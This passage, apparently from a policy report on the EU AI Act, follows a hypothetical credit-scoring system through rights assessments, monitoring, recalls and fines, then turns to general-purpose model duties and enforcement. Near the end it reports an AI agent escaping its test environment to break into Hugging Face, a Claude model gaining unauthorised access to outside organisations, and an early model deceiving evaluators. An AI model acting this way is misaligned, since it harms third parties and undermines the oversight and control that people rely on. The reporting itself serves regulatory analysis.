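| What must the authority do? | Nothing specified | Give written advice, normally within eight weeks, if it thinks the processing would break the law |

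The data protection authority can also use its other powers, including banning the processing. A bank that has filed the form under Article 27 must still consult the data protection authority if a high risk remains, but it can avoid doing so by rating the risk as medium. Article 27 gives the bank no such reason to understate the risk, because the bank must notify the market surveillance authority whatever it concludes. The legislators could have combined the two rules by requiring every covered deployer to notify and those with a high remaining risk to wait for an answer.

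### Cross-references and the draft template

Under the 2024 wording, the rights assessment had to "complement" a data protection assessment that already met some of the obligations. Under the Omnibus, the deployer can now refer to the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy them into the rights assessment.

EDRi accepts this where the earlier document covers the same point. It worries that deployers will declare that the data protection assessment covers everything and never do the rest. A data protection assessment should in principle consider all rights, but EDRi finds that most organisations concentrate on data security. It adds that some harms come from automation itself or from non-personal data.

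Under this wording, a data protection assessment cannot completely replace the fundamental rights assessment, because a deployer may refer to it only for obligations already met. The bank's data protection assessment might describe which data the system uses and who can see them. It would probably not explain why seasonal workers receive low scores, or what happens to people who cannot get a loan. The questions deployers have to answer will partly determine whether they notice the difference.

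The questions in the AI Office's template for the fundamental rights impact assessment are still in draft. The office opened a consultation on the template and an explanatory notice on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Comments are due by 15 January 2027. The template follows the six elements of Article 27, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to it. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission will also offer as an automated online tool.

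Mantelero warned in 2024 against relying on a questionnaire, and even more against automating one. He argues that a form can collect facts about the system and its users, but experts have to judge the effect on rights in the particular context. An authority can compare fifty banks' answers much more easily if they all answered the same questions, though, and he gives little weight to this advantage of a standard form.

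### Mantelero's method

Mantelero proposes a fuller method in three stages. The deployer first describes the system and its setting, asks whether it needs AI, and identifies the rights at stake. It then analyses the risk to each right. Finally, it adopts measures against the risks, checks whether the measures work, and repeats the analysis when circumstances change.

The analysis uses four variables for each right. The probability of harm and the exposure of the affected group together give the likelihood. The gravity of the harm and the effort needed to reverse it give the severity. The assessor rates everything as low, medium, high or very high, and combines the ratings in a matrix. The bank's experts might reach these results:

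| | Equal treatment of group B | Data protection |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | High | Low |
| Exposure of the affected group | High | High |
| **Likelihood** | **High** | **Medium** |
| Gravity of the harm | High | Medium |
| Effort to reverse it | High | Medium |
| **Severity** | **High** | **Medium** |
| **Overall risk** | **High** | **Medium** |

Under this method, the deployer may not average the two columns, because excellent data security does not make discrimination acceptable. The deployer must rate each right separately before considering whether a competing interest justifies a restriction. The deployer can also use the ratings to compare designs. For example, if the software company halved the wrongful refusals in group B, the bank could check whether the probability fell from high to medium.

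Mantelero finds faults in older methods that his own avoids. The Canadian government's tool adds up points, of which the effect on rights can account for at most 20 of 126, or 16%. If an agency earns at least 80% of the points available for protective measures, the tool cuts its impact score by 15%, and he found no evidence for either figure. A model by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, sorts harms into fixed bands by the number of people affected. If a health system discriminated against all 5,000 patients with a rare disease, the harm would fall in the lowest band. Mantelero would instead measure exposure as a share of the affected group.

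His method has its own weakness because experts choose the ratings and design the matrix. Two competent experts could disagree about whether wrongly refusing a fifth of group B's creditworthy applicants counts as a high or a medium probability, and the bank selects the expert. But he requires a record of every choice, so an outsider can at least question it.

The approach is spreading anyway. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for the Commission that is not official guidance, adapts it for researchers who apply for EU funding. Under the note, ethics reviewers should ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). In October, the Catalan data protection authority released a free program that rates four risk indicators for each right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases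 free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*).

### Whether affected people have a say

Article 27 does not require the bank to consult applicants. Parliament's version would have required deployers, other than small and medium-sized firms, to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible, including equality bodies and consumer agencies, and to give them six weeks to respond. Mantelero regrets that this requirement was dropped, although he considers even that proposal a limited form of participation. Gill-Pedro notes that critics have faulted the final text for not requiring meaningful engagement.

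The practical objections to such a duty are that future loan applicants are not an organised group and that full details of the model could help fraudsters. But six weeks is short compared with the years a bank may use a system, and a consumer group can help without seeing the code. It could point out, for instance, that fruit pickers earn most of their income in four months, which a model may misclassify as unstable employment.

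Deployers can consult people voluntarily. Gill-Pedro argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public authorities, which may assess more than it requires or decide not to use a system. In his view, providers could not challenge such a decision as a barrier to the EU's internal market. If the courts agree, a city could make consultation a condition of using any high-risk system. Amsterdam's experience suggests that consultation would not always determine what a city does, because the city continued with its welfare model after its own council of benefit recipients had called for an end to the experiment.

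### Evidence from practice

No deployer has yet had to file an assessment under Article 27, so the little evidence available comes from older kinds of assessment. Companies have assessed their effects on human rights for years, including at a mine in Eritrea. Mantelero reports that they have mostly done so in response to a crisis, and that they decided for themselves which recommendations to follow.

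Data protection assessments are a closer comparison because they are compulsory and must be done beforehand. Mantelero found that they pay minimal attention to rights other than data protection and usually treat them superficially. EDRi has the same impression. Neither gives figures, and both favour stronger rights assessments, but their agreement is a reason to take the risk of copying seriously.

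There seem to be no reliable figures on how many such assessments organisations complete, how good they are, or how often they lead to a project being dropped. This is partly because organisations can usually keep the assessments private and have little reason to announce that they dropped a plan at this stage. In Amsterdam, the data protection officer approved the welfare model, and the city shelved it only after a live pilot had gone badly.

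Newer research fills little of this gap. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) notes that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed AI developers, vendors and users for a January 2026 report. Interviews can reveal what organisations find difficult, but not how often an assessment changes a decision. Mantelero tried out his four variables at three expert meetings between 2022 and 2024 and received positive feedback. This suggests that specialists find the variables usable, but not that a bank would act on the result.

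The AI Office is recruiting deployers to try the draft template on their own systems and has asked them to volunteer by 4 December 2026. The trial would be much more informative if it recorded whether deployers changed or abandoned a system as a result, and if a second team independently assessed some of the same systems.

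## Monitoring a system in use and taking it off the market

Suppose that by 2029 the software company has certified its scoring system, the bank has filed its rights assessment, and the system scores almost 1,000 applicants a week. If the system does more harm than anyone expected, the software company, the bank and the market surveillance authority all have duties to act. Most of these duties begin only when one of them has reason to think that something is wrong.

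### What the provider must do after the sale

Article 72, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, requires the provider to follow a written monitoring plan. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use, and check that it still meets the requirements. The software company can hardly do this alone, because it may see the scores, but only the bank knows who repaid and which refusals its loan officers reversed. Article 26 requires the bank to pass on information only "where relevant".

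The 2024 Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. One provider might plan to compare error rates by group every month, and another might plan to read its customers' complaints once a year. The Act requires monitoring to be proportionate to the risk, so an authority could object to the second plan, but it would have no minimum frequency to cite.

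If the company has reason to think that the system breaches the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately. A withdrawal stops further supply. A recall also covers the copies that deployers already have, which are returned, switched off or taken out of service. If fifty banks were using the scoring system and the company only withdrew it, those banks could keep using it.

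### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report "serious incidents" to the authority in the country where they happened. These are deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident. The table gives the deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

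| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, which harms people in several Member States | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

For AI in medical devices, and for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights law. It therefore does not require a report when a surgical robot injures a patient.

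The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns. That should work fairly well for traffic control software that causes a fatal crash, but less well for credit, because an ordinary wrongful refusal is not a serious incident. The system could wrongly refuse 940 of every 10,000 applicants for years without anyone having to send a report. The results for group B would be reportable if they amounted to unlawful discrimination, but someone must first conclude that they do, and the company has little reason to do so quickly.

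### When the bank must stop

Article 26 requires a deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. This is the quickest way to stop a harmful system, because the deployer doesn't have to wait for an order.

For banks, however, the Act treats the monitoring duty as fulfilled if they follow the rules on internal governance in financial services law. Those rules mainly aim to keep banks sound. A bank could therefore meet the duty by watching closely for loans that go bad, without ever estimating how many creditworthy applicants it turns away. The exception mentions only monitoring, so the duty to suspend use of the system seems to remain. But a bank that does not look for wrongful refusals will seldom find a reason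 to suspend it.

The Act takes its definition of "risk" here from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, under which a product presents a risk if it could do harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. The bank must therefore judge whether the possible harm is acceptable, as the software company did before the sale, and again there is no numerical threshold to apply.

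### How an authority takes a system off the market

The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the procedure for the authority.

1. The authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
2. It evaluates whether the system complies with the Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If it finds risks to rights, it must also work with the national bodies that protect them.
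3. If the system does not comply, the authority orders the provider, the deployer or another company in the supply chain to correct, withdraw or recall it.
4. It may set the deadline, which can be no later than 15 working days, or earlier if the law on the product concerned says so.
5. If the company does not do enough in time, the authority must take provisional measures. It can ban or restrict the system in its own country, withdraw it or recall it.
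6. It notifies the Commission and the other Member States, which have three months to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified, and the other national authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures too.

If the Commission or another state objects, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the notification to decide whether the national measure is justified. For many regulated products, equivalent procedures in product law replace these steps.

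The deadline of 15 working days is strict. In those three weeks the bank would wrongly refuse about 160 more people, even after loan officers had reviewed the refusals. But Article 79 sets no time limit for the evaluation in the second step, and if that took a year, the bank would wrongly refuse 2,820 more people. The authority does have the means to work quickly, since the provider must give it full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other methods have failed.

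Stopping the system would not necessarily help, because the loan officers made more wrongful refusals before the bank bought it. If the bank relied on their judgement alone again, the total would rise from 4,700 a year, before any review, to 6,000. Wrongful refusals would fall from 1,500 to 1,200 in group B but rise from 3,200 to 4,800 in group A. Ordering the company to fix the model's treatment of group B would be better than a recall if the company could do it, but retraining and retesting a model in three weeks is difficult. The authority might have to choose between leaving an unfair system in use and returning to loan officers who make more wrongful refusals overall.

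### Compliant systems that still present a risk

The European Commission's *Article 82* allows the authority to act even if it finds nothing wrong with the file. The data may be representative, and the company may have recorded the gap between the groups and given reasons for accepting it. But if the authority finds, after consulting the national equality body, that a compliant high-risk system presents a risk to fundamental rights, it must require the company or the bank to remove that risk within a set period. The company must then correct the system for every bank it supplies in the EU. The Commission reviews the measure and decides whether it was justified.

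Under Article 82, an authority can order a company to change a system even if its file is complete and it has a CE marking. But the authority must first evaluate the system under Article 79, and it needs a reason to start that evaluation. Article 82 also refers only to "appropriate measures", without mentioning withdrawal or recall. An authority could argue that a recall is appropriate when nothing else removes the risk, but the company would probably dispute this.

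The European Commission's *Article 83* covers systems that lack a CE marking, a correct declaration of conformity, a registration, an authorised representative where one is required, or available technical documentation. The authority first tells the provider to fix the problem. If the provider does not, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system, or have it recalled or withdrawn. On the wording alone, an authority has a clearer basis for recalling an unregistered system than a fully documented one that discriminates.

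### Fines

Article 99 sets the maximum fines, and the Member States write the detailed rules.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers under Article 16 or deployers under Article 26 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority or notified body | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover |

The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for breaching its duties as a deployer. If the software company had a turnover of €5 million, its maximum fine would be €150,000, which may be less than the cost of rebuilding the model. A recall is probably the greater threat to a company of that size.

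Article 16 includes the duty to take corrective action, so the fines in the first row apply to a provider that ignores a known breach. The list does not name Article 73, so the penalty for an unreported incident will depend on national law unless an authority treats the failure to report as a fault in the provider's quality management system.

### From a refused applicant to a recall

The authority needs a reason to investigate, and an applicant who was refused credit could provide one. The bank must tell her that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about her. Article 86 entitles her to a clear explanation of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision, unless another EU law already gives her that right. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think someone has breached the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. For a bank's use of credit scoring,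 this authority is normally the national financial supervisor, though a different one may be responsible for the software company.

The table follows a creditworthy woman from group B. The right-hand column shows what has to happen before the case can go any further.

| What happens | The case stops here unless |
|---|---|
| The bank refuses her application | She doubts the decision |
| She asks for an explanation and learns that several short jobs lowered her score | She or a consumer group notices that many people in group B get similar refusals |
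| She complains to the financial supervisor | An official sees a possible risk and opens an evaluation |
| The supervisor obtains the company's test results | Somebody compares the error rates of the two groups |
| It finds rates of 20% and 10%, concludes that the company breached the Act, and orders a correction | Somebody checks whether the correction worked |
| The correction fails, and the supervisor recalls the system in its own country | Authorities elsewhere follow up the notification |

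The obstacle in the second row is the hardest to overcome. An accurate explanation of one decision may not reveal discrimination, which shows up only when someone compares many decisions. The applicant cannot make that comparison, and the bank may not have tried to.

Her complaint also places few duties on the authority, which must take it into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures. Article 85 does not require the authority to investigate her case, tell her the result or answer by a certain date. An employee of the software company who had seen the figures for group B might be a more effective source, and Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

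Even a successful complaint would not get her the loan or any money, because the Act contains no right to compensation. She would have to rely on data protection, anti-discrimination or national liability law. Article 110 allows consumer organisations to bring collective actions over breaches of the Act, which helps people whose individual losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. Even in a collective action, a claim for damages would need a basis in another law.

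### Equality bodies and the change to Article 77

An equality body receives complaints from many people, so it is well placed to notice what a single applicant cannot. Under the 2024 version of Article 77, the national bodies that protect fundamental rights could request documents kept under the Act directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the Omnibus, they must now request the documents from that authority, which must give them access without undue delay and obtain the material from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents are not enough to determine whether someone has infringed rights, the body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the system.

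The new arrangement spares companies duplicate requests and requires the two sides to help each other. The equality body also keeps whatever powers it has under other laws. But it now depends on an authority that may be slow, have other priorities or not exist yet. In the lending example, it would have to ask the financial supervisor for evidence about a bank that the supervisor might have failed to check.

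Ireland's human rights and equality body, IHREC, asked in its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment on EU Interpretative Note* for changes to EU guidance on Article 77, so that bodies like itself could promptly obtain, understand and use the documents the article covers. It also objected that the Omnibus proposal was going ahead without an adequate impact assessment. The final text sets no fixed deadline for handing over documents, so IHREC's concern about delay remains reasonable.

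### Whether the authorities are ready

According to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026), Member States had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and set their penalties. A week before that date, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most of them behind schedule. The journalist 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, cites a European Parliament briefing which found that only eight states had notified the Commission of a single point of contact by March 2026. That count does not show how many states had a working authority, because a state can name an authority but notify the Commission late.

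Ireland is among the countries that have chosen their regulators. It assigned high-risk AI in the financial sector to certain existing ones, according to Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update*, so an Irish applicant in our example would know where to complain. Spain has set up a separate agency, AESIA.

Denmark was still undecided in August 2026. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that the government's bill had lapsed because of the March election and the ministry planned to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. Data Ethics Council chair Johan Busse said that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen, an industry representative, was also annoyed, because companies cannot postpone compliance until the authorities are ready.

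Figures on enforcement staff and funding are scarce. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives the size of the Commission's evaluation unit, but that unit covers the most advanced general-purpose models, so the figure does not show how many people at a national financial supervisor could examine a credit score. The Commission must report on the resources of national authorities by 2 August 2028, eight months after the duties for Annex III systems begin.

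The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities can already act on prohibited practices and missing disclosures. They cannot yet enforce the high-risk requirements, so there are no orders against high-risk systems by which to judge those requirements. Signs of activity are modest so far. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that Member States compared experiences of market surveillance at a meeting on 18 November, and that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents.

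### Stating compliance as an error rate

A well-staffed authority would still have to decide when a system had become too unreliable. The Act requires continuing compliance, but it does not specify how confident a provider must be that its system still works, or how long a test result remains good evidence. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes stating compliance as a failure rate for a particular version of a system and a particular mix of cases. The statement would include a confidence level, an expiry date and a fallback for when it lapses.

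For the bank, such a statement might be that the current version, with review by loan officers, wrongly refuses fewer than 6% of applicants. The company would have to show this with 97.5% confidence, and the statement would expire after a year. If nobody renewed it, the loan officers would decide without the system.

The company could fall short of this standard even though its result of 5.64% is below its limit of 6%. Suppose the result comes from a test of 10,000 applications, 564 of which ended in a wrongful refusal after review. At 97.5% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 6.1%, so the company could not make the statement. It would need the same result from a test of about 17,000 applications. Neither Article 9 nor Article 72 requires the company to do this calculation.

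An acceptable overall failure rate can also hide a high failure rate in a small group. In one of deVadoss's simulations, the maximum acceptable rate is 5%, and a system fails for 15% of a group that makes up 1% of all cases and for 2% of everyone else. An audit of 400 random cases would approve the system 85% of the time. An audit of 1,600 would almost always approve it, because the overall rate is below 5% and a larger sample measures it more precisely. If a system did work acceptably for the small group, the auditor would need 312 cases from that group to have a good chance of confirming it, or about 31,200 cases in all if they were chosen at random. If seasonal workers were 1% of the bank's applicants, it would take more than seven months to receive 312 applications from them.

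The proposal also deals with companies that choose convenient test cases. The software company could test its system mainly on salaried applicants, for whom it works best. In simulations where the true failure rate was too high, letting deployers describe their own mix of cases raised the chance of wrongful approval from 0.2% to 46%. A large enough penalty for descriptions that did not match real use brought the chance back to about 0.2%.

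All these results come from simulated data. The proposal also assumes that someone can later establish whether each decision was right, and a bank normally cannot do this for the people it refuses. The bank could still set a limit for something it can observe, such as the share of refusals that loan officers reverse in each group, but that share would depend on the officers' judgment as well as on the system. The proposal would make the company state its 6% openly, but it would not settle whether 6% is acceptable.

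deVadoss is slightly too harsh in writing that the Act contains no expiry, since certificates from notified bodies lapse after four or five years. The criticism does fit credit scoring and most other uses in Annex III, where no certificate exists.

He also warns against judging success by the number of reported incidents. If the bank switched off the scoring system, reports about it would stop, while loan officers wrongly refused more applicants. An authority could avoid this mistake by asking the bank to count errors both with the system and without it. The Commission has to publish a monitoring template by September 2027, and could use it to recommend this count, a confidence level and a date for the next test. The template will be guidance, so a provider could still choose a vaguer plan.

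## Assessing and releasing general-purpose AI models

A credit score has one purpose, so the software company can at least list the ways it might fail. The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude can draft letters, write software or, once another company has built a product on it, assess loan applicants. Its developer cannot foresee every use, and some dangers, such as help with a cyberattack, come from what the model can do, whatever its developer intended.

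The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, in Articles 51 to 55. A developer needs no conformity assessment or CE marking to release such a model, and the Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, enforces the rules.

### When a model poses systemic risk

The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations), according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning frontier models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

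Article 51, which is in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers often estimate the number with a simple formula:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. Training a model half that size on the same text takes about 6 × 10²⁴, which is under it.

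A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Such an alert needs a simple majority of the panel (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

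The threshold is useful because a company can work out before training whether its model will cross it. But it measures how much computation went into training a model, not how dangerous the model is. A smaller model trained on better data could be just as good at finding security flaws, and the stricter duties would apply to it only if someone noticed its capabilities and the Commission designated it.

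### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on their models the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties do not apply to free and open-source models without systemic risk.

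If the software company built its credit score on someone else's model, Article 53 would entitle it to a description of the model's capabilities and limitations. The description could hardly include the rate of wrongful refusals in group B, because the model's developer knows nothing about this bank. The software company would still have to test the finished system and complete the whole high-risk procedure.

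Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by "adversarial testing", in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its development, release or use
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

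These duties began to apply in August 2025. Providers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how much risk is too much or which tests to run. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can rely on a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the Member States' AI Board have confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance.

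*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has not signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they meet them.

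### How a company assesses its model under the Code

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. It first requires the company to write a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses risks, who is responsible, and what level of risk it will accept. The company must finish its first framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and send it to the AI Office within five working days. The law firm Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* notes that the framework must also cover models still in development.

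For each model, the company then identifies the systemic risks. It must always examine four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

It must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, but can conclude that none of them is systemic for its model.

Testers then evaluate the model. They have to try hard to bring out everything it can do, because a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look weak. A model that breaks into 46% of simulated computer networks on its first attempt might manage 54% with better tools and several attempts.

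The company compares the results with its "risk tiers", levels of capability it defined in advance. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can do. The company also describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when its models will reach the next one. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If it sets a tier at 50% of the simulated networks and its margin at five percentage points, a model that scores 46% must have the safeguards for that tier.

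The company chooses the tier, the margin and the test, and must justify its choices. A competitor could set the tier at 70% and release an equally capable model without the extra safeguards. This is the same freedom that Article 9 gives the software company over wrongful refusals, except that here the AI Office automatically receives the company's reasons.

The safeguards can include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, and giving a small group of users access first. The company must also protect the model's parameters from theft by outsiders or employees. The company may proceed only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withhold the model.

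### Outside evaluators

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions. The company may skip this testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It may also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

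The second exception is understandable, because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks. But whether it applies depends on how the company defines "qualified" and how attractive the company makes the work. The first exception could matter more in practice, because companies release new versions every few months and each may seem only slightly different from the last.

### The report and the release

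The company sets out its results in a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and any reports by outside evaluators. In the report, the company must also explain why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable.

The AI Office has to receive the report by the time the company releases the model. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 working days later, provided it first sends an interim version with its main reasons. Neither the Act nor the Code requires the company to wait for a reply, so it can release the model on the day it files the report.

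The company updates the report when the risks change materially and, for its most capable models, normally at least every six months. The public may see much less, because signatories publish a summary of their frameworks and reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Anthropic's public system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, shows roughly what such a report contains, although it predates the Code and newer models have replaced Opus 4. The card describes tests for help with weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous work and deception. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the company's own threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version and advised against releasing it because it deceived people so often. Anthropic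 changed the training and released a later version. The warning came early enough for Anthropic to act on it, and Anthropic decided how to respond.

After release, signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. A final report follows within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

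### The powers of the AI Office over models

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 and 101 it can do the following:

| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Request documents and information | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluate the model itself or through independent experts | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
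| Require a provider to comply or reduce a risk | When necessary; for risk reduction, after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
| Require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When necessary and appropriate |
| Fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | When it intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, or refuses information, access or a required measure |

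Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can be given access to the source code, the model's parameters and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission may also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot see what the evaluators are testing.

The same regulation lets the Commission act before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only to find that, at first sight (prima facie), the provider has broken the Act. Of the rules on models, this one comes closest to a power to stop a release, but the Commission can use it only if it knows enough about the model in time.

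### Systems built on a company's own model

The Omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model as well, and of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include products covered by Annex I, critical infrastructure, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. For credit scoring, the result depends on who built what:

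| Who builds the credit-scoring system | Who supervises the provider |
|---|---|
| The software company, on another company's model | The national authority |
| A model developer, on its own model | The AI Office |
| The bank, on its own model | The national financial supervisor |

In the second case, the national supervisor would remain responsible for the bank as deployer. If it suspected that the developer had broken the Act, it would have to ask the AI Office to investigate. The Office would have up to four months to say whether it will act. In four months, the bank would wrongly refuse more than 900 people, even after review by its loan officers.

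Once the Office does act, it has considerable powers. It can inspect and seal business premises, question staff, appoint outside auditors and make a company's promises legally binding. If an investigation finds a breach, it can charge the company for the investigation. A company that ignores its decisions risks daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which is €5 million a day for a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding promises, including any penalties.

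### Enforcement since August 2026

The powers took effect days after a serious incident in July 2026, when an agent running on OpenAI models escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9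 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

On 14 October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine and no restriction or recall of a model.

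The companies may have a good defence. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers say this exclusion covers both incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives that view some support, since it expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development.

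The two provisions are easiest to reconcile when the company sells the model. The Commission can then ask whether the company's risk assessment took proper account of what happened in testing. If the company never released the model, Article 2 looks like a serious obstacle, even though the damage to Hugging Face was just as real. Article 2 brings "testing in real world conditions" back under the Act, but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, a definition that hardly fits an escape.

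### Limits that companies set for themselves

A criticism of this arrangement is that a company decides which risks it will accept, judges its own model against those limits, and releases the model without waiting for anyone else's opinion. Competition makes this worse, because a company that finds its model just over a limit loses weeks of sales if it holds the model back, and it can revise the limit in its framework as long as it gives reasons.

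Defenders can answer that the AI Office sees those reasons, can demand access to the model and can have it withdrawn. The Office also receives the framework before the company releases its first model under it, so it can object to a weak limit early. Prior approval would require a regulator to understand each new model about as well as its developer does, and few regulators could do that today.

That answer depends on how quickly the Office can work. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. SaferAI had joined other organisations in urging the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants the Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models, which seems sensible given the size of its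 teams.

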